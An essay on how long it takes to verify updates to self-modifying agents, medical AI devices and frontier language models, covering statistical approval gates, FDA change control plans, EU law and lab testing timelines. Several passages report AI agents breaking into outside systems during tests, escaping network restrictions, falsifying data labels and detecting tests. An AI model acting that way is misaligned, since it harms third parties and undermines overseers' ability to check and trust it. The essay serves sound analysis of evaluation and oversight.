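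A short calculation, which is not in Scrivens's papers, shows that both conditions can then hold. Suppose the gate can test a version on as many independent tasks as it likes, and each result follows one of the two bell curves above, with averages Δ standard deviations apart. To keep false approvals within α<sub>k</sub> and approve safe versions with probability 1 − β, it needs

*n*<sub>k</sub> = (*z*(α<sub>k</sub>) + *z*(β))²/Δ²

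results, where *z*(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the average that a bell curve exceeds with probability *p*. With Δ = 1, β = 0.1 and a total budget of 5%, the gate needs 11 results for the first update, 33 for the hundredth and 77 for the millionth. The number grows roughly as 4 ln *k*/Δ². The false approval rates add up to no more than 5%, while the gate approves 90% of safe versions at every step, so the true approval rates have an infinite sum.

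The theorem therefore leaves out verification time. A gate limited to a fixed effort per update must eventually approve almost nothing, but one that can take slightly longer each time doesn't have to. Scrivens's own experiments are consistent with this. Two gates based on safe reinforcement learning methods made 17 and 54 false approvals when they could simulate only part of the robot's behaviour. With access to the full safety test, both made none and still approved some safe versions.

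Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own method. If the evidence from each test is bounded in a certain way, the expected number of approvals over an endless sequence is finite. But for tests with up to 512 win-or-lose results and a 5% budget, the bound is 2<sup>512</sup> × 0.05, or more than 10<sup>152</sup> approvals, which no operator would ever reach.

More evidence solves the problem only if the difference between safe and unsafe versions, Δ, doesn't shrink. If Δ falls to a tenth of its size, the gate needs a hundred times as many results. The results must also be independent and reflect how the version will behave in use. Looking at the same features 77 times adds no evidence, and neither do extra tests if the version can recognise a test and behave well only then.

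### SEA and the time a gate takes

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a coding agent that uses a version of Wu and colleagues' gate. The language model stays frozen, but the agent can change its harness, or scaffold. The gate runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks with the same random seeds and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It subtracts an allowance for how much the edit changes the distribution of results, then accepts the edit if the adjusted bound is no more than a small tolerance below zero. An approved harness may therefore be slightly worse than the one it replaces, and these losses could add up over many edits even without test errors.

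SEA's error allowances fall as 1/(*k* ln²(*k*+1)), which is among the slower schedules that Scrivens's main theorem doesn't cover. This schedule barely changes the number of examples an update needs. In the earlier calculation for a gain of 0.02, the hundredth test would need about 123,000 examples instead of 125,600. Sengupta says he has not proved the whole arrangement safe, because the agent influences both the edits and the data used to judge them.

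A round with this gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other parts of the system together, so Sengupta switched it off in the main experiments. When he ran the gate alone, it accepted no edits, which is unsurprising because his benchmark had only 52 tasks. Even if the gate had used all of them for one edit, Wu and colleagues' simplest test would have required a measured gain of about 38 points.

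The run in which the gate accepted nothing also shows how much results vary by chance. The agent solved 36 of the 52 tasks, although it was effectively the same as a control version that had solved 29. Sengupta recognises that this seven-task difference was luck. But he credits the full system, without the gate, with a smaller gain of five tasks over the same control. He reports only single runs and doesn't claim that the gain is statistically significant.

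### Safe Harness and the cost of the last few failures

Safe Harness, the framework in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), separates the tasks an agent fails from those it already handles. It accepts an update only if the update gains enough on the failed tasks and changes average results on the others by no more than a set limit. Suppose an agent fails 20% of tasks and the limit for the other 80% is 0.03. The update could then lower the overall score by up to 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 on those tasks, so its gain on the failed tasks must raise the overall score by more than 0.024, plus a margin for measurement error. As in Wu and colleagues' method, the chances of error allowed at each step add up to a limit for the whole run.

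This rule stops working when few failures are left. With a limit of 0.03 and pass-or-fail tasks, an agent that fails fewer than about 2.9% of tasks can't get any update approved, even one that fixes every failure and breaks nothing, because the possible gain is smaller than the loss the rule allows for. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which uses the measured loss of each update instead of the largest permitted loss. It can approve further improvements, but needs more precise measurements as the gains get smaller.

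They prove a minimum number of runs that applies to other testing methods too. Let *Z* be the share of outputs that count as failures and *u* the distance between the current score and a perfect one. In the worst case, any method that reliably rejects bad updates and approves good ones at least half the time needs, on average, at least *Z*/(10*u*) runs of the candidate when the candidate is worse. For *Z* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.002, this is only 10 runs, so it is a poor guide to the number actually needed. But the minimum doubles each time *u* halves, if *Z* stays the same. The proof requires *u* to be at most half of *Z*, so it doesn't cover pass-or-fail tasks on which every failure scores zero.

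Cai and colleagues also measured how often a lack of evidence blocks good updates. They used DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, and generated 96 proposed updates in each of three ways. After testing on 48 tasks, they approved two of the first 96 and none of the other 192. They then ran the proposals on separate tasks, three times each. Judged by their average results, 26% to 39% of the proposals met the target for a useful update.

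Those shares are uncertain and probably include some lucky results, but at least one rejected proposal was a real improvement on the separate tasks. In the original test, its estimated contribution to the overall score was 0.146, but the lower bound was 0.038, below the required 0.05. After more runs, the lower bound was 0.055. The operator had rejected a good update because the original test was too short.

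## Approving a range of updates in advance: medical devices and EU law

If a regulator has to approve every update, the wait is usually months instead of hours. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 168 machine-learning medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2024. The median review took 162 days and the longest took 887. At the median pace, a manufacturer that retrained its algorithm every month would have five newer versions ready before the FDA decided on the first, and reviewing two years of monthly updates one after another would take more than ten years.

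The FDA used to avoid the problem by approving only locked algorithms, which stay the same after approval. A changed algorithm needed its own review, and the old version stayed in use until that review ended. This kept unreviewed versions away from patients, but it also delayed improvements. In 2019, the FDA proposed reviewing a range of changes in advance, and Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022.

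### The predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

- In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make.
- In the modification protocol, it sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change.
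- In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

Once FDA has cleared the plan, the manufacturer can make any change that fits it without a new submission. For most devices, the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* allows FDA to clear a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the changes and if it remains substantially equivalent to its predicate, the earlier device that FDA compared it with.

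A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it is a major change to the device's intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer also can't get open-ended approval to improve its algorithm. In a 2024 draft covering all medical devices, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, FDA asked for "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can test.

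Few manufacturers had used the option by 2024. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of that year's 168 devices, or 17%. The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

### Fibresolve and its first update

Fibresolve is software that checks CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA took 562 days to authorise the original version, from June 2022 to January 2024. The manufacturer, Imvaria, submitted a change control plan in June 2025, and FDA cleared it after 130 days. Most devices go through the same type of review, which took a median of 151 days in 2024. The plan therefore saved little or no time on the first update, but it could save about five months on each later one.

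According to the clearance letter and summary from FDA (2025), Imvaria may make three kinds of change to Fibresolve: alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs besides the CT scan. Each new version must perform about as well as the prior one, by the statistical standards used in the original review. Using Fibresolve to diagnose a different lung disease would change its intended use and so require a new submission.

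*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the first update under the plan. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper. Version 2 adds a second model, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

They ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 who had the disease, version 2 detected 37 and version 1 detected 34. Of the 217 who didn't, version 2 wrongly flagged 26 and version 1 wrongly flagged 29. The versions disagreed on 10 patients, and these counts imply version 2 was right about 8 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance.

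The plan required Imvaria to show only that version 2 was non-inferior to version 1, not that it was better. Version 2's sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) could be at most 10 percentage points lower. The same margin applied to specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly leaves unflagged). Version 2 passed easily, with sensitivity only 1.2 points worse at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

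A narrower margin would have required far more patients. Suppose two versions disagree on 6% of patients with the disease. A standard test with a 5% error rate needs about 50 such patients for a ten-point margin, and about 5,100 for a one-point margin, to have a 90% chance of passing an equally good version. A wide margin makes the test much smaller, but it also allows larger losses.

### How small losses accumulate

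If each version only has to be non-inferior to the last, a series of acceptable losses can add up to an unacceptable one. With a one-point margin, a device that starts at 90% sensitivity could in principle fall to 80% after ten updates. A version one point worse would rarely pass, because passing requires evidence that the loss is less than one point. But a version half a point worse would usually pass a large enough test, and ten such updates would still lower sensitivity by five points.

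Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019; journal version 2021) studied this decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Their rule is stricter than plain non-inferiority because an update must also improve at least one measure, but this doesn't prevent the decline. Suppose one update loses half a point of sensitivity and gains a quarter point of specificity, and the next does the reverse. After ten updates, both measures are 1.25 points lower. Anyone who compares the latest version with the first can see this decline, unlike one that appears only after a test's time limit.

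Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies with a five-point margin. In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse in this alternating way. In another, each proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Average sensitivity over time, improving proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 68.2% |
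| Approve everything | no better than chance | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 75.3% |
| The same, with extra budget for proven improvements | 77.7% | 75.7% |

Comparing each proposal only with the latest version lowered sensitivity by about seven points over roughly nine approved updates. Comparing it with the original version prevents this, but allows a device to lose any gains it has made since. In a third simulation, where proposals alternately improved and declined, comparison with the original ended at 75% sensitivity, while the policies with an error budget ended at 80%.

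Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. In the ten-update example, no new version could then be more than one point below any earlier one, including the original, unless a test was wrong. To limit such errors, the policy has an error budget that limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 consecutive periods. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Over 150 periods, this allows about two bad approvals. A permanent budget, like that of Wu and colleagues, would give a stronger guarantee but make approvals increasingly difficult.

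The second remedy gives the manufacturer extra budget whenever it shows that a new version is better than the last proven improvement. This helps only if improvements are large and frequent. When the manufacturer only retrained the same model on more data, the extra budget made almost no difference.

Both remedies slow down good updates. When proposals were improving, average sensitivity was 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than when updates were compared with the latest version. Feng and colleagues also mention a 4% gap between the final versions, but their table shows almost none. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80%, so stricter testing only delayed the gains. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

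These error limits hold only if patients and data stay much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of versions changed over time, the first remedy ended at 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for a device that never changed, though the average gap was only 2.5 points. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops policies for approving updates when the data change.

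Whether Fibresolve's performance could keep declining across updates depends on what "the prior version" means. For version 2, the prior version was the original, but version 3 might only be compared with version 2. Two ten-point losses could then reduce sensitivity from 41% to 21%. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also used fixed thresholds of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, which would stop the decline earlier if every update has to meet them.

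The U.S. Code also requires FDA to use the version it originally cleared, not one changed under a plan, as the predicate for a later device. Losses under one plan therefore don't lower the standard for the next submission.

### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. This assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Paragraph 4 of *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions a new operating system or software architecture as possible examples.

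Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes.

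The exception doesn't match the American plan exactly. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but Imvaria's engineers built version 2 of Fibresolve themselves, so that version may not qualify. Medical devices must also comply with the EU's separate medical device law. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, it is unclear how the two sets of rules apply to devices that keep learning.

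A self-updating agent would fit the description of a learning system more easily, but its provider would have to determine the changes in advance. Simply permitting the agent to edit its own prompts probably wouldn't be enough, because Article 43(4) refers to changes in performance as well as in the system. The provider would presumably have to state how far the agent's behaviour may change.

Providers have no practical experience with the exception yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

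### What the manufacturer still has to test

Approval in advance removes the regulator's review of each update, but someone still has to test the new version. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer collects the data, runs the test and decides whether the version has passed. FDA has reviewed the method but doesn't see the result before the update goes into use.

The test can take longer than the review it replaces. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, so a test on new patients would have taken longer than FDA's 130-day review of the plan. Imvaria avoided this wait by reusing the 300 patients from the original study, whose diagnoses it already knew.

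This is reasonable for one update, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that none of these patients were in the training data. But if Imvaria tests every later version on the same 300 patients, it may end up fitting the software to them. An independent body could reduce this risk by holding the test data and regularly adding new cases.

Reusing the test also carries over its weaknesses. In its original review, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, FDA noted that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment. It also disagreed with the study's main measures of success, and concluded that the device offered "a small probable benefit". It required a further study after release, using modern scans. Testing both versions on the old scans can show that version 2 is about as good as version 1 on them, but it can't resolve these doubts.

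The manufacturer's interests may also differ from those of patients. Feng and colleagues point out that companies have sometimes changed products to extend patents or to make them harder for competitors to match. A company that judges its own updates might choose a wide margin or a favourable test, so the regulator has to examine these choices when it approves the plan.

Approval in advance doesn't help with changes that nobody foresaw. If a new type of scanner makes Fibresolve unreliable and the plan doesn't cover the fix, Imvaria may have to file a new submission and wait months for a decision. Listing broader categories of change would avoid some of these delays, but would also let through changes whose effects nobody had considered. For example, the category "model architecture modification" could cover anything from adding one layer to replacing the whole model. Unlike a mathematical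 certificate for nearby versions, it doesn't limit how much the device's behaviour can change.

The difficulty is greater for an agent that writes its own patches. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, adding summaries of past work made the agent refuse far fewer harmful requests, yet a plan might well have listed that change as routine. Unless the plan permits only a short list of exact edits, safety depends mainly on the test after each patch, and the agent has to wait for the result.

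## Checking time at frontier AI laboratories

In the United States and the EU, a company can release a new language model without waiting for a regulator's approval, so it decides how long to test. Companies publish some of these durations in system cards, the documents that report a model's tests. The checks are often short. Staff were using two of the most capable models of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before the assessments of those models were complete.

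Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-6 Astra installs its own updates. People train each new version, decide whether it is ready and release it, so they can always choose to wait. This could change if models take over more of the research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) put Astra below OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

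### A 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Because Mythos Preview was so capable, the company added a 24-hour period in which only a small test group could use the first deployable version. During that period, Anthropic kept the model out of internal coding tools, where it could have acted on the company's own systems.

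During those 24 hours, a team ran about a dozen short assessments in parallel. One replayed a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents. In another, security specialists tested whether the model would copy out its own weights. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026. The system card came out on 7 April, according to a summary of it, hugobowne's *Overview*. Staff had been using versions of the model for six weeks before the full assessment was published.

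The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the behaviours that later concerned Anthropic most. These appeared during monitored internal use, which produced a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions before the final one. Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed them. Its automated tester struggles to simulate very long work sessions, and a small test group can't provide the variety of tasks that a whole company does. The short time available also encouraged the team to look for the most obvious problems.

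Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day. Anthropic's monitoring later detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000. Even if the true rates were that high and the responses were independent, a reviewer would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt to get around restrictions, and about 1.5 million for the same chance of seeing clearly dishonest behaviour.

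A check with a time limit can't show what a model does only after working longer than that limit, even if more machines produce more responses. When OpenAI's experts had Astra look for a way to break into a web browser, it first succeeded after 29 hours, longer than a one-day review would allow.

Anthropic's full assessment also relied partly on evidence from internal use, so the company couldn't have completed it in that form without an uncertified window. In the meantime, it could only limit what the model could do and watch it closely. Anthropic changed the training several times in response to what it saw, so the final model is not the version that passed the 24-hour review.

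### GPT-6 Astra before and after release

OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of Astra before internal use could begin, and a period of restricted use before staff could widely use it as a coding agent. OpenAI doesn't say how long either step took. It introduced both steps after a security incident in July, when some work with Astra was already under way, and paused any work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. OpenAI then used what it learned from internal use to shape the safeguards for the public release on 3 September, so internal use of Astra also began before the release assessment had ended.

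OpenAI revised the system card after release. On 9 September, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Neither change reversed a decision, but anyone who relied on the first version had a somewhat different account of the evidence.

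A monitoring system also reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the model works for outside users, and can stop a conversation. It runs alongside the model instead of approving each action first. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. The judge that Melo and colleagues propose would avoid this delay, but every output would have to wait for the judge's decision.

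Nineteen days after Astra, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It skipped its tests for the most serious level of biological risk on Luna because Luna had scored below an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test for the next level down. This saves time in the same way as a certificate that covers nearby versions. However, no theorem guarantees that a model with lower scores on the easier tests will also do worse on the harder ones.

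### What outside evaluators get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut some testers' time for safety testing from months to days. The published record is more mixed. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects durations from system cards and evaluators' reports, compiled with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot checks. The table shows some of these figures, along with OpenAI's figure for Astra. METR and Apollo Research are independent organisations that test AI models, SecureBio studies biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body.

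| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo, UK AISI | less than a week |
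| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

METR's testing time grew during 2025, from about one week to two or three weeks. The two shortest times in the table, three days each, are both from 2026, but they come from other evaluators with different tests. Older figures that make testing look much longer aren't directly comparable. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but it didn't say how long they had access to the model. The table also leaves out evaluations with no published length. For Astra, OpenAI gives no duration for the evaluations by SecureBio or by Irregular, a security company.

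The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. No evaluation in the table lasted that long. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it could first access exactly four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks. Twenty business days is also longer than the 19 calendar days between Astra and the next two models, Sol and Luna. A company could still have met the standard for all three by testing them at the same time, because Sol and Luna didn't have to wait for a verdict on Astra.

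Sometimes an evaluator has too little time to reach a verdict. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without that assessment.

Apollo's three days with Astra were enough for a large number of runs. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this behaviour. But Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.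 Another 10,000 runs of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because the model might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. More realistic tests could help, but they would have to be built first.

UK AISI also had limited time with Astra. It examined whether people could follow and monitor the model's reasoning, but couldn't complete the evaluations for agents, which work through many steps with tools. It therefore made no claim about how well a monitor would work on Astra overall. Its report on the model's abilities is still useful, but a company deciding whether to rely on a monitor also needs that overall assessment.

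### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal access to a long-horizon model, which can work on a single task for a long time. Later that summer, the company stopped some of its training.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, although Astra had not been involved. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. Smaller work resumed under stricter controls. The largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, was held back until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back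 some smaller experiments.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and set no date.

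On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August, it reported in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

Both companies paused tests as well as training. An evaluator has to let an agent act to test what it will do, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Keeping a new version out of use until it has been checked therefore protects the operator only if the test environment can contain that version. When it can't, the operator has to stop checking too, and the pause doesn't produce any new evidence about the model's behaviour until testing resumes.

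OpenAI ended its August pause because it had improved its containment and monitoring. These measures reduce the damage an unsafe model can do during training, but they don't show that the model is safe. OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose.

A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. Because the developer can't test the finished model, the argument would have to rest on containment, forecasts of the model's capabilities, and tests of intermediate versions. For each test, the developer again has to choose between pausing training until the results are in and letting the model change in the meantime.

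### Where checking falls behind

A longer testing period doesn't help if the tests are too easy. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on noisy trends and on the impressions of its own staff. Several of OpenAI's tests have the same problem. OpenAI stopped using two cybersecurity tests for Astra because newer models scored too high for the results to be informative.

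METR's time horizon measure has reached a similar limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current set of tasks. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the tasks could no longer measure how far above 16 hours it might be.

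The 16 hours are human working time. A model may finish such a task much faster, and an evaluator can run many tasks at once, so the test need not take 16 hours. The difference between human and model working time can be very large. For example, UK AISI gave Astra a horizon of 31 minutes on competition mathematics when the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which leaves it almost no time to work on the problem.

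Building the test takes human time. To extend the scale to 40 hours, METR would need tasks of that length and estimates of how long people take on them. Timing one person on one task would take a full working week. If models improve quickly enough, the new tasks may become too easy soon after they are ready.

Computing power limits checks less than people's time does, at least when evaluators can split the work across many chips. One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia A100, an older chip. Running on 10,000 A100s, it would take 20 hours. People who have to read and understand the results can't speed up in the same way.

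The same pressure appears in ordinary software work. He and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers whose pull requests doubled, and studied the load on their reviewers. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that another developer usually reads before accepting. If reviewing already took more than half of the reviewers' available time, twice as many requests of the same size would make the queue grow until the team found more reviewers, rejected requests unread or read each one less carefully. A company whose models write more of its code could easily end up checking that code less thoroughly without deciding to.

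### The dispute over pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* also supports a slowdown. Amodei believes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that development needs to be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

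Evaluators embedded in an AI company could gain time without delaying a release. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 a little under two weeks before the launch, and had even less time to test it. An embedded evaluator could start designing experiments months earlier, while the model was still in training. But the evaluator would also need permission to publish an unfavourable verdict, or the company could ignore it.

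Competition is the main obstacle to waiting. A company that waits alone may fall behind one that doesn't, and its caution does little for overall safety if the less careful company then leads development. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei's call for coordination is consistent with this, since no company would lose its position in a joint slowdown. But every serious competitor would have to take part, and President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

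Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's pauses also show that a company can stop without an agreement. But OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after their models had already broken into other organisations' systems, so their pauses don't show that companies will pause before something goes wrong.

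Delay also harms users. Anthropic considers the benefits of Mythos Preview, especially for defending computer systems, large enough to justify "seemingly-manageable risks", and released the model only to a small number of partners for that purpose. OpenAI similarly argues that defenders need to find and fix security flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Both companies sell the models, but their point is sound. If a model can find a dangerous flaw in widely used software, every week of waiting leaves the flaw open for someone else to find.

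A new model may be safer than the one it replaces. In a simulation, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 real tasks from its staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. On these figures, delaying Astra would have kept in use a model that misbehaved more often. But a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless actions unusually rarely, but that when it did, the consequences tended to be more severe than with earlier models. Halving the number of incidents would not reduce the total harm if each one did more than twice as much damage.
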